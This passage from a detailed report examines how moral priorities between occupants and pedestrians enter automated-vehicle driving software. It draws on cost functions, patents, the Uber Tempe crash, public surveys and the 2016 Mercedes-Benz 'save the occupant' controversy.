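# Carmakers' responsibility for the moral rules in automated driving

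## How moral rules get into a car's driving software

In an automated vehicle, software does all the driving, at least under set conditions. Since about 2015, journalists and philosophers have asked the companies that build such vehicles whether a car that can no longer avoid a crash protects the people inside it or the pedestrian in front of it. Mercedes-Benz answered in favour of the occupants in October 2016, then withdrew the answer within about two weeks. Even if a company declines to answer, its software will do something in that situation, and what it does depends on choices that people at the company made months or years earlier, some of them without any thought of ethics.

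An unavoidable crash is one in which every manoeuvre available to the vehicle risks serious harm to someone. Better sensors cannot rule out such crashes. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of a car waiting at a traffic light, boxed in by other vehicles, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Goodall knew of no earlier published research on how highly automated vehicles ought to crash.

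### Who is driving

Software takes on more of the moral problem as it does more of the driving. The standard scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering standards body SAE International, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, which this report calls driver assistance, software steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human must supervise and remains the driver. From Level 3 up, the system drives while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may still ask the human to take over, but Levels 4 and 5 do not require that, and Level 5 works everywhere. In its chart for general readers, SAE (2021) describes someone using a Level 3 feature as "not driving", even in the driver's seat.

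SAE assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, not how the person behaves. Someone who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) doubted that this division would hold in an emergency. The paper cites a test-track experiment in which a quarter of the participants read while the car steered itself, and highway design guidance implying that a driver at 100 km/h needs 7 to 14 seconds to take in an unusual situation and respond. Many crashes leave less time than that, so the software would keep control and make the moral choice, whatever was promised in the manual.

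### From sensors to a manoeuvre

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect data. Perception software sorts the data into objects, such as a van or a cyclist, and prediction software forecasts where each will go over the next several seconds. Planning software then generates a path for the car, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. To choose between candidate paths, the planning software can score each one with a formula called a cost function and pick the path with the lowest score.

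A moral rule can enter a car's driving software as a number that someone writes into the cost function. It can also be a side effect of another decision, such as how hard the car may brake, or a pattern that the software learns from driving data.

### A weight in the cost function

Goodall's crash paper gives a cost function in what Goodall calls a primitive form:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X is the set of possible outcomes of one candidate path, and x is a single outcome in that set. s(x) measures how bad the outcome is, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. The sum is the path's expected harm. Estimating the probabilities is technically harder, but Goodall sees the moral difficulty in choosing s, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale. Someone also has to decide whether a death inside the car counts the same as a death outside it.

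An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on that. A pedestrian steps out, and the car can only brake in a straight line or swerve. Braking gives the pedestrian a 0.30 risk of death and the car's one occupant a 0.01 risk. Swerving cuts the pedestrian's risk to 0.02 but raises the occupant's to 0.20.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Occupant's risk | Score, equal weights | Score, occupant weighted double |
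|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Swerve | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The car swerves when the occupant and pedestrian have equal weights, but brakes in a straight line when the occupant's weight is doubled. If w is the occupant's weight, the score is 0.30 + 0.01w for braking and 0.02 + 0.20w for swerving. The two scores are equal when 0.28 = 0.19w, or w is about 1.47. Valuing the occupant 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian is therefore enough to make the car save the occupant here, even if nobody writes a rule to "always save the occupant".

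Equal weights do not guarantee that the car swerves either. If a second occupant faces the same risks and everyone counts equally, the scores are again 0.32 and 0.42, so the car brakes straight. With only one occupant, the car also brakes straight if the prediction software estimates the pedestrian's risk at 0.20 when it is actually 0.30, because the scores are then 0.21 and 0.22. Nobody reviewing the weights would notice that estimating error.

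A Google patent includes illustrative numbers for weighing the risks of a manoeuvre. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) reproduces the patent's table for a car stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car could move left to see better, at some risk. The table gives hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and colliding with an oncoming vehicle 20,000. Multiplied by their tiny probabilities, these become penalties of 1 and 2 points. Interfering with a planned right turn costs 50 points, more than seven times the table's four collision penalties combined. The magnitudes are only examples, as Goodall warns, and cars on the road may not use them. But writing such values down is useful because, after a crash, an investigator could ask for the calculation, trace it and question the 50 points for the turn. A later research planner,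 described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), goes further by including several ethical principles as explicit weights.

### Side effects of other design choices

Settings that look like plain engineering determine much of how a car affects the people around it. Goodall points out that a car's position in its lane, its following distance and the room it leaves a pedestrian all carry some risk of a crash. A Google patent describes a car with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car shifts towards the small car, presumably because that would be the milder collision. This is sensible for any single car, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without either group having been consulted.

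A braking threshold is a harsher example. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes, examined the software of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. The operator got no alert at the start of that second. If braking within the limit could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked to the limit; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber did not design the software to brake as hard as possible when doing so would only make an unavoidable crash less severe.

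Uber set the threshold because of false alarms, which were a legitimate concern. A car that brakes violently for nothing endangers its occupants and whoever is behind, and rear-end collisions made up 25 of the 37 other crashes and incidents in the test fleet's automated driving. But when detection was late or uncertain, the threshold spared the people in and behind the car a sudden stop and left the person in front dependent on one operator's attention. The design favored occupants, whether or not anyone at Uber intended it to. The company later changed the software so that it also brakes to its limit to make a crash less severe.

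### Habits learned from driving data

End-to-end learning, in which a neural network maps sensor data directly to steering and speed, is replacing the chain of separate modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat Tesla's 2024 release of Full Self-Driving version 12 as the turning point, when one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system. Wayve and Waabi are also building end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

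Engineers commonly train a driving network in two stages. It first learns to imitate human drivers by predicting how they used the wheel and pedals. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it by rewarding behavior such as keeping wider safety margins or changing speed more smoothly, often in simulated situations too dangerous to stage on a road. Imitation tends to reproduce what Nebot and Berrio Perez call "human-style biases", and reinforcement learning can correct them only to the extent that its rewards favor the right behavior.

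In 2014, Goodall described a moral problem with neural networks that learn from human drivers. A driver may push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and a network that learns from such drivers will learn what people do, which may be far from what they think is right. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to protect their own customers first. Goodall warned that a manufacturer could hide a preference for them in a complicated network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it. This was conjecture, with no evidence that any company had done it, but a preference that arose by accident would be just as hard to detect.

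Engineers shape how a learned driving network weighs people's safety by choosing the recordings and rewards used to train it, rather than by writing in a numerical weight for occupants. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a learned driver trained in two modes. The cost function counted the risk to everyone in the "ethical" mode, but only the risk to the car itself in the "selfish" mode.

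Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, combines learned behaviour with written limits. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training by reward and penalty in simulation, after years of heavy reliance on recordings of human driving. According to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer checks each path the learned model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. Waymo presents this as the alternative to a black box, an argument that, as Axios observed, also favours the company with the longest head start. Still, the layer gives an inspector something definite to examine. Neither post states how Waymo's rewards or limits weigh a passenger against a pedestrian.

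### The trolley problem and the road

Public discussion of these moral rules has leaned on a thought experiment that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Many people would allow that but think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the tram, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) takes the trolley problem proper to be the question of what could justify that difference. In the driving version, a car replaces the tram and the car's software replaces the bystander.

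Replacing the bystander with driving software changes the moral problem. The bystander knows what each choice will bring, whereas the software works with estimates. Goodall imagines a car that must decide whether to change lanes when it has detected a pedestrian on the pavement with 90% confidence, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and has 98% confidence that its blind spot is clear. The bystander also has to decide on the spot, while a programmer settles the car's response "ahead of time", with time to reflect and without the excuse of panic. Finally, the bystander acts only once, but a carmaker can install the same rule in every car of a fleet. Over enough miles, even a slight bias in how the software divides risk will cause extra injuries among the people it disfavours.

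In the trolley problem, the people on the tracks are equally innocent, but a real crash may start with someone's recklessness. Nyholm reports the view of Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen that the reckless party may fairly bear more of the risk. In a chapter on machine ethics, Goodall insists that a car must protect even those at fault. The two positions are compatible, but they would lead to different weights in the driving software.

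Some philosophers reject the comparison outright. Rebecca Davnall argues that for a car in working order, braking hard is always safer than swerving when a crash is unavoidable. If she is right, the swerve in the worked example above would never be the better option. Geoff Keeling replies that such cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and are useful because they reveal priorities. Goodall uses one this way to argue that a car that always minimised total injury would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, and so penalise the careful rider.

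Davnall may well be right about most emergencies, but "brake hard and stay in lane" is still a rule that someone has to build into the software, and Uber's software in 2018 did not follow it. Traffic law does not give a complete answer either. Goodall uses the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a branch lying across the lane. A reasonable driver would cross the double yellow line when the road is clear, but a car that followed the law exactly would wait until someone removed the branch.

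### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the car in the worked example gives its occupant double weight, brakes in a straight line, and kills the pedestrian. Asking who is responsible can mean at least four different things. One is what caused the death, and the causes include the braking path, the speed, and the pedestrian's step into the road. Another is who owes compensation, or liability, which the law can place on a company or an insurer whether or not anyone behaved badly.

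Blame is also a separate matter, because it requires a person or organisation that did wrong, knowingly or through carelessness. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine has caused harm and no one seems fairly to blame. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) similarly separate moral, legal and causal responsibility in medicine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find four gaps where others see one. Of the four, only one concerns culpability, and the others concern moral accountability, public accountability and what they call active responsibility.

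Responsibility also includes a duty to make good decisions in advance and to explain them. For now, this duty rests mainly with the vehicle's designer, who Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) note in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* is mainly responsible for balancing safety, travel efficiency and ethics. A company can fail in this duty before anyone is hurt, by choosing a weight of two without being able to justify it, or by training a network without ever testing how it divides risk between the people inside the car and those outside. After a death, it may be impossible to blame any one engineer, even though the company could have tested the network.

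## 2014 to mid-2016: Carmakers' first answers and what buyers said they wanted

In 2014 Google was developing automated cars more aggressively than any carmaker. Pritchard (2014), in *Self-driving cars*, quoted Ron Medford, the safety director of Google's car project, on how a car should choose between bad outcomes: "we really haven't studied that issue". The project was focused on common driving situations and defensive driving, in the hope that unavoidable crashes would be very rare.

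Four months earlier, though, the US patent office had granted Google a patent that quantifies part of the problem. In *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (US patent 8,781,669), Teller and Lombrozo (2014) drew up the penalty table that Goodall later reprinted and explained how a car would use it. In their example, a car behind a truck has a 60% chance of reading the traffic light correctly, and moving into the next lane would raise that to 90%. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points, so the move gains 30. The car then subtracts penalties for what might go wrong: a hit from behind (3), an oncoming vehicle (2), a pedestrian running into the road (1), the truck itself (0.5) and the loss of useful views from its present position (1.5). These total 8, leaving a score of 22, which is above the example threshold of 10, so the car moves. If it plans to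 turn right at the light, an extra 50 points raise the total penalty to 58, and the car stays where it is.

The pedestrian adds only one point because the patent puts the chance of hitting one at 0.001%. It rates hitting a pedestrian as five times as severe as being hit by an oncoming vehicle, even though the latter endangers the people in the car. Taken at face value, these illustrative figures give the pedestrian's safety priority over that of the people in the car. But they concern a car that can safely stay where it is, so they do not settle what happens in an unavoidable crash. Still, the inventors had a method for weighing a struck pedestrian against a passenger's annoyance (another of their "bad events") well before Medford called the issue unstudied.

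The next patent in the register, US 8,781,670, dates from the same day. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014) covers where a car places itself in its lane when an object is nearby. In December 2015 Chris Urmson, by then head of Google's car project, gave the company's clearest public answer at a US government transport research centre. According to the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*, Urmson said that the car could not judge the worth of one person against another, "convict versus nun". Google had looked for a version of the problem that engineers could work with. Its car tries hardest to avoid vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and lastly stationary objects.

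Read literally, Urmson's ranking does answer the question. If a car can only avoid a cyclist by hitting a wall, it hits the wall and its occupants take the risk. But he ranked the things a car might hit, not the people inside it. The ranking also leaves out speed, so it treats hitting a wall at 15 km/h the same as hitting it at 100 km/h, which is far more dangerous for a passenger. His answer therefore didn't establish how much danger Google's car would accept for its passenger in order to spare a pedestrian.

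### Doubts that the question was real

Urmson also called the trolley problem "a fun problem for philosophers" and pointed out that human drivers in an emergency simply react. In IBTimes UK's *Self-driving cars to affect UK motor insurance industry, warns Volvo chief*, Trent Victor, Volvo's senior technical leader for crash avoidance, gave a fuller argument for setting the problem aside. Victor argued that an automated car would slow down or change lanes early enough to resolve any conflict with other traffic. If a conflict arose anyway, the car would have so little time left that braking would be the main thing it could do. On this view, it would never get as far as making an ethical decision.

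The first half of Victor's argument is a fair description of careful driving, but it depends on other people driving carefully too. Foresight would not help Goodall's boxed-in car at the traffic light. The second half resembles Davnall's position. It also determines who bears the harm, because a car that always brakes in a straight line will never steer its occupants into a wall to save someone in the road.

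Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) reported that Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, the research division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the cars had yet to encounter a trolley problem. At the time of Urmson's talk, the test vehicles had driven a little over 2.2 million miles, about 1.3 million of them (58%) in automated mode. That is a short record for judging an event that both sides expected to be very rare, and a production fleet would drive far more.

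Other companies acknowledged the question but did not answer it. In January 2015 Dieter Zetsche, the head of Mercedes-Benz's parent company Daimler, raised it on stage before unveiling a concept car, the F 015. One of his examples, reported in CarAdvice's *Mercedes-Benz CEO outlines major hurdles for autonomous cars*, was a car that had to sideswipe either a mother with a stroller or an 80-year-old man. He wanted the industry to solve such questions jointly. BMW had brought together specialists in technology, ethics, social impact and law. Patrick Lin, who had discussed the subject with Google, Tesla, Nissan and BMW, knew of no other company with an internal group of that kind.

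Carmakers showed more interest in private than in their public statements. HeraldNet's *What are the 'ethics' of self-driving cars?* describes a workshop on the ethics of automated driving that the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes held for 90 engineers and researchers, including some from Tesla and Google. About a week later, the chief executives of General Motors and Ford each visited him on the same day. Gerdes had at first thought ethics "a bit of a fringe topic" for automated cars and assumed that cutting road deaths was moral enough. Carmakers were among the thirty companies helping to fund the Stanford laboratory, including some research that made them uncomfortable.

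Lin thought private interest was not enough. According to Pritchard, he held that carmakers had a duty to show they had wrestled with these questions and to publish their answers. Bernard Soriano, who handled automated cars for California's motor vehicle department, also expected that "there will have to be some sort of explanation", though the department was not writing rules on this.

### Promises to pay

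Companies were much more willing to say who would pay after a crash. In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, told a seminar at the Swedish embassy in Washington that Volvo would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in automated mode. As the title of Volvo Cars' *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving* indicates, Samuelsson mainly used the speech to call for one set of American rules instead of differing state laws.

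Korosec (2015) reported in *Volvo CEO* that, among competitors, Audi thought it was too early to take a position, General Motors stressed that the driver of its current cars was "still ultimately responsible", and Ford would not disclose its view. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes*, Google and Mercedes-Benz went further, telling the television programme *60 Minutes* off camera that they would accept liability if their technology was at fault.

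Audi changed its position within a year. At the Paris motor show in the autumn of 2016, its sales chief, Dietmar Voggenreiter, said that Audi would be responsible when the Level 3 system planned for its next A8 was driving. The system would work at up to 65 km/h and let the person behind the wheel read or write emails. Pettendy (2016), in *PARIS MOTOR SHOW*, presented this as Audi joining Volvo, but Voggenreiter said, "This is the legal situation, it's not big news." A year later, in *Audi to own up to self-driving car accidents* (2017), the company's Thorsten Leonhardt said that the driver's insurer would compensate the victims and then recover the money from Audi, provided the driver had used the system as intended.

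Voggenreiter had a point about the law. For *Why You Shouldn't Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents*, Harris asked John Villasenor, a product liability expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, about Volvo's pledge. Villasenor replied that if an automated car caused an accident, the manufacturer "was already going to be squarely in the liability chain". American law already lets people sue over careless design, a defective product or a missing warning, and Harris concluded that the carmakers' promises were probably unnecessary. Volvo's promise of "full liability" also had exceptions. Volvo's Erik Coelingh told Harris that the company would not accept liability for crashes that another road user caused, or for a customer's misuse of the system. Those exceptions are reasonable, but they leave open the disputes that are hardest to settle, in which the software and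 a human both contributed to the crash.

So the pledges added little to what Volvo and Audi would have owed under the law anyway. They also excluded nobody. Volvo can promise compensation to both an injured passenger and an injured pedestrian, estimate the bill for a whole fleet, and build it into the price of the car. But the car cannot protect both of them first, so a rule of occupant priority, which puts the people inside the car before those outside, settles before any crash that the pedestrian comes second.

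A stated priority could also hurt a carmaker in court. In *Google's self-driving cars will make terrible defendants*, Higginbotham (2015) reported how Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, answered a question about a car forced to choose between a bad option and a worse one. Norvig said that because the car has 17 cameras and its code can be inspected, the company cannot claim that the car failed to see or did not know what it was doing. The company might argue that the same choice is right 999 times out of 1,000, but the opposing lawyer will answer that the court is trying only this case. By the same reasoning, a public promise to save the occupants would be useful evidence for the family of a dead pedestrian, because it would show that the company had decided in advance to put the occupants first.

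A liability pledge also doesn't show whose safety the software prioritises. A company that pays for every death its cars cause, inside or outside the car, has a financial reason to keep the total low, but it also has a commercial reason to favour the buyer. Researchers could at least try to measure how strong that commercial reason might be.

### Six surveys and a social dilemma

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), published in *Science* that June, reports the results of six online surveys run between June and November 2015. The researchers recruited 1,928 US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. The surveys described crashes in which an automated car must kill either its passenger or some number of pedestrians, or, in other versions, must swerve into a bystander to save a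 group. The researchers call a car "utilitarian" if it minimizes deaths, even when that means killing its own passenger.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Sacrificing one passenger or killing ten pedestrians | 76% thought the sacrifice more moral |
| 2 | 451 | The same sacrifice to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number |
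| 3 | 259 | Buying a car that minimises deaths or one that protects its passengers, with a family member aboard | Median likelihood of buying 19 against 50 |
| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among ways to program a car | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Making the sacrifice a legal requirement | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
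| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with or without such a law | Median likelihood 21 against 59 |

Participants in the third study rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a family member in the car with them than when they imagined riding alone, but the average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. Participants in the first study suspected that manufacturers would fall short of their moral standard. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median rating for the most moral program was 85, but their median prediction of what cars would really do was 70.

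Respondents were nevertheless more willing to buy a car that would protect its passenger. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person gains by leaving the sacrifice to others, although everyone would do better if nobody did. Whatever cars other people own, a buyer is safer in one that protects its passenger. But if every buyer chooses one, the roads fill with cars that will kill ten pedestrians to save one passenger, which puts those same buyers at risk whenever they are on foot. At a press conference, Bonnefon compared the dilemma to taxes, saying it is good if everyone pays, and "not bad either if everybody but myself paid the taxes" (Griffin, 2016, *People want self-driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians, study says*).

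Governments often deal with such problems by compulsion, as when schools require vaccination, so the last two studies asked about a law. In the fifth, participants were more willing for the law to require the sacrifice when software was driving than when a person was. Even in the most favourable case, where software saved ten people, their average willingness was only about 40 out of 100. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without a law and 21 with one, the largest gap in the paper. This led the researchers to warn that if a law requiring self-sacrifice makes people put off buying automated cars, and those cars are much safer than human drivers, the delay could kill more people than the law saves.

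An invented example illustrates the warning. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, automated cars would cut that to 100, and a self-sacrifice law would save another 5 a year. If the law delays the changeover by one year, 900 more people die, and the law would need 180 years to save as many. If it holds back only a tenth of the traffic for a year, 90 more people die, and it would need 18 years. The warning is strong as long as unavoidable crashes are rare and automated cars are far safer, but nobody had shown either on public roads by 2016.

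The same numbers also weaken the case for expecting a long delay. In that region, a buyer who switches to an automated car escapes most of the danger of driving, even if the car would sacrifice its passenger in a handful of cases a year. Refusing the car because of those cases would leave the buyer less safe too. The surveys described the sacrifice to participants in detail but did not tell them how rarely it would happen. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the emotional effect of such scenes is out of proportion to their frequency, and write that the gap in the sixth study reflects public feeling at the very start of a debate and may not last.

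### What the surveys could not measure

The researchers concede that Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans, but note that experiments on moral judgment there have generally given robust results. They adjusted for age and sex, since young men were consistently the most enthusiastic about automated cars, and dropped the participants (typically about 10%) who failed a simple attention check. A better sample might shift the percentages, but seems less likely to eliminate a gap as wide as 21 against 59.

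The answers about buying are a bigger problem, because nobody taking part could buy an automated car in 2015 and their answers committed them to nothing. Enthusiasm was low even for the car that protected its passengers, which reached a median of only 50. Real buyers also consider price, comfort and general safety, and they would probably never see the weights in the software. The sixth study also can't distinguish people who dislike government mandates in general from people afraid of being sacrificed, since both would give the same low answer.

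The scenarios also made every outcome certain, which the researchers list as a limitation. They give the example of a car that could avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall, where its passenger would be more likely to survive the crash than the rider would be to survive being hit. Planning software works with such probabilities, and asking people whether they approve of a car sacrificing one person for certain does not show how much extra risk to a passenger they would accept to lower the risk to a pedestrian.

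The second study's result for a single pedestrian deserves more attention than it got. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one person, so the 76% in the first study supported sacrificing one person to save ten, not putting pedestrians before passengers. In a crash between one occupant and one pedestrian, most participants already agreed with the carmaker, or at least did not want the car to kill its passenger.

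News reports made these findings simpler and more alarming for carmakers than they were in the paper. Griffin's article attributed the 76% to the study's participants as a whole, but it came from 182 of them. Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, wrote that most of the 1,928 participants would not buy an automated car unless it put their safety first. But no question in the six studies went to all of them, and the paper reports the buying results as median ratings and point shares, not a count of refusals.

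Bonnefon and colleagues wrote that manufacturers and regulators would have to be consistent, avoid public outrage and avoid discouraging buyers, and that these aims might be incompatible. A company that announced it would minimise deaths could expect to lose customers, at least if a competitor promised to protect them. A company that announced it would put occupants first would please those customers, but it would also be telling everyone outside the car, including the same customers when they were on foot, that their safety came second. Carmakers could avoid alienating either group by saying nothing, and they did so until a journalist at the Paris motor show, where Audi had just called its liability pledge no big news, asked a Mercedes-Benz manager whom the company's cars would protect.

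## October 2016: Mercedes-Benz puts occupants first, then withdraws the statement

The journalist was Michael Taylor, and the manager was Christoph von Hugo, who was in charge of driver assistance systems and active safety at Mercedes-Benz. On 5 October 2016 the Australian site motoring.com.au published Taylor's report under the headline "Save the driver, says Benz". Taylor wrote that Mercedes-Benz would program its future Level 4 cars to save their occupants. He said the company had "unequivocally answered" the question of whether to sacrifice one occupant for an errant pedestrian, or for ten.

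The American magazine Car and Driver followed on 7 October, according to Motor Authority's *Mercedes denies claims its self-driving cars will prioritize own occupants*. Car and Driver's version also covered Level 5 cars, and much of the later coverage drew on it. The British magazine Auto Express had its version, *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians*, online by 12 October, when The Register's *Mercedes answers autonomous car moral dilemma* credited it. American public radio reported the story a day later. On 17 October, twelve days after the answer was first published, the car site Jalopnik published a denial that Mercedes-Benz had emailed to it.

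### One conversation behind the reports

Each outlet presented the interview as its own. Taylor's first report has von Hugo speaking to motoring.com.au, while Auto Express says "safety executives" told it the news, although it quotes only von Hugo. All three versions almost certainly come from one conversation. NPR's *Carmakers question the future of the automobile, the driver and the industry* (2016) names Taylor as Car and Driver's reporter in Paris, so he wrote the first two. The quotations in Auto Express match his nearly word for word, including the error "It will be occur much less often", which may be von Hugo's slip or Taylor's typo. A group interview with several reporters would also fit this evidence.

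Von Hugo gave at least one separate interview at the show. Top Gear's *Q&A* (2016), dated 3 October, covers reliability and when a highly automated Mercedes would go on sale. Top Gear did not ask him whom the car would save.

So all three publications rely on Taylor's account, and if he misheard something, the mistake would appear in each of them. He seems to have had a fuller record than he first used, because the Car and Driver text includes words missing from his Australian report, among them a concession that automated vehicles will not be able to prevent every dangerous situation. No version reverses the meaning of another.

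In every version, the claim about how Mercedes-Benz will design its cars is the reporter's paraphrase. In the quotation, von Hugo gives a reason for saving the occupant but does not mention a decision by the company. Neither Taylor's first report nor Auto Express prints the question he was answering. He may have been announcing a settled policy, or explaining how he would think about the problem, years before the company had such a car to sell.

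### What von Hugo argued and what the headlines kept

He argued that the car should protect the people it can be sure of saving. If you know that you can save one person, he told Taylor, "at least save that one. Save the one in the car". You could sacrifice the car and the people in it to spare someone outside, but you would not know what happened to that person afterwards, because these situations are "often very complex".

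He gave no example of what might go wrong after a swerve. Business Insider's *Why Mercedes' decision to let its self-driving cars kill pedestrians* (2016) gave some: the car could hit a tree and a falling branch could kill the child the car had swerved to avoid, or the car could cause a second collision with a school bus.

Von Hugo also thought the question would matter less than people believed. He said that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations, and that automated cars would be far better than the average driver. The 99% figure doesn't cover what the car does when prevention fails, which Mercedes-Benz expected to happen sometimes. In July 2016 Jochen Haab, another of its safety managers, had called road deaths "inevitable" even with automated cars and mentioned a tree falling directly in front of one, according to Carsales' *Autonomous car deaths "inevitable"*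 (2016). Von Hugo was stricter about rare hardware failures, telling Top Gear that a power steering failure in one of 10,000 cases would be unacceptable in an automated vehicle.

Headlines reported von Hugo's conclusion but left out his reason and the condition he had attached. The Register's headline had Mercedes replying "Yeah, we'll just run over pedestrians". Brown's article did give von Hugo's reason, but its headline, *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers*, presented a priority for saving occupants as a decision to kill pedestrians. Several headlines also changed "occupants" to "the driver", although nobody drives a Level 4 car while the system is engaged. The most serious omission was that von Hugo had been speaking of cases where you can be sure of saving only one life. By 24 October, a week after the denial, Boing Boing's *Mercedes' weird "Trolley Problem"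 announcement continues dumb debate about self-driving cars* (2016) was describing the driver as saved "in every instance" and bystanders as "always" sacrificed.

The Register also misread von Hugo's remark that "you could sacrifice the car". It thought he valued a car above a human being, when he was talking about sacrificing the people inside.

The headlines had some basis, though. A car that saves its occupant instead of a pedestrian does kill the pedestrian, and Taylor's own opening sentence was also unconditional.

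### Does certainty favour the occupant?

Suppose that staying on course is certain to save the car's one occupant and kill all n pedestrians in its path. Swerving kills the occupant and saves each pedestrian with probability s, which is less than 1 because of the complications von Hugo had in mind. Swerving then leaves n × s survivors on average, compared with one for staying on course, so it saves more people on average whenever n is greater than 1/s.

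| Each pedestrian's chance of surviving if the car swerves (s) | Average survivors, 1 pedestrian | Average survivors, 2 pedestrians | Average survivors, 10 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 7.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Von Hugo is right at every value of s below 1 if there is one pedestrian, but wrong if there are two and s is 0.70. For the ten pedestrians in Taylor's report, staying on course is better only if each has less than a 10% chance of surviving the swerve. Some crashes may be that chaotic, but not knowing what will happen next isn't evidence that the chance is that low. The averages hold even if the pedestrians' fates are linked, for instance because one skidding truck would kill them all.

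Von Hugo may have been thinking about certainty rather than averages. Taken literally, his advice is to pick the action that is sure to save the most people, so one certain survivor outweighs any number of probable ones. This rule is coherent, but it can lead to more deaths on average. If s is 0.70 and the pedestrians' chances are independent, swerving saves at least one of two pedestrians 91% of the time. With ten pedestrians, the chance that none survives is about six in a million, and the rule gives up six lives on average to avoid that risk.

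The assumption that the occupant certainly dies in the swerve is also doubtful. Unlike pedestrians, people in cars have seat belts, airbags and a crumple zone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the occupant has a 0.99 chance of surviving if the car stays on course and 0.60 if it swerves, while a lone pedestrian has a 0.20 chance if it stays on course and 0.70 if it swerves. Staying on course then leaves 1.19 survivors on average and swerving leaves 1.30, so the car should swerve even for one pedestrian. Von Hugo's argument worked in the one-against-one case only because, in that example, the pedestrian's survival was uncertain and the occupant's death was certain.

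The reasoning also doesn't always favor the occupants. Jalopnik's *Mercedes Decides Who An Autonomous Car Should Save* quotes the scenario that Car and Driver used to introduce von Hugo's answer. A group of children runs into the road, and the car, with no time to stop, can avoid them only by driving into a speeding truck or over a cliff. If it goes over the cliff, it will certainly not hit the children. A rule of saving the people who are sure to be saved would then require weighing one known group against another, and there are more children. That rule matches "save the occupants" only when the occupants are the ones sure to be saved.

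In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2019) turned the quotation into a formal rule and found further oddities. The rule allows an action only if it is not guaranteed to kill anyone inside the vehicle whom another action could save. In their example, four pedestrians are stranded on a busy road and two automated cars, a and b, are too close to stop. Each car can pull left, go straight, or pull right and hit a bus.

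If car a is a Mercedes, it may not pull right, because hitting the bus is guaranteed to kill its own passengers. It may pull left, because a head-on collision with car b is possible but not guaranteed, depending on what b does. Read this way, the rule prohibits only manoeuvres that are certain to kill the passengers, and would permit one with a 99% chance of killing them.

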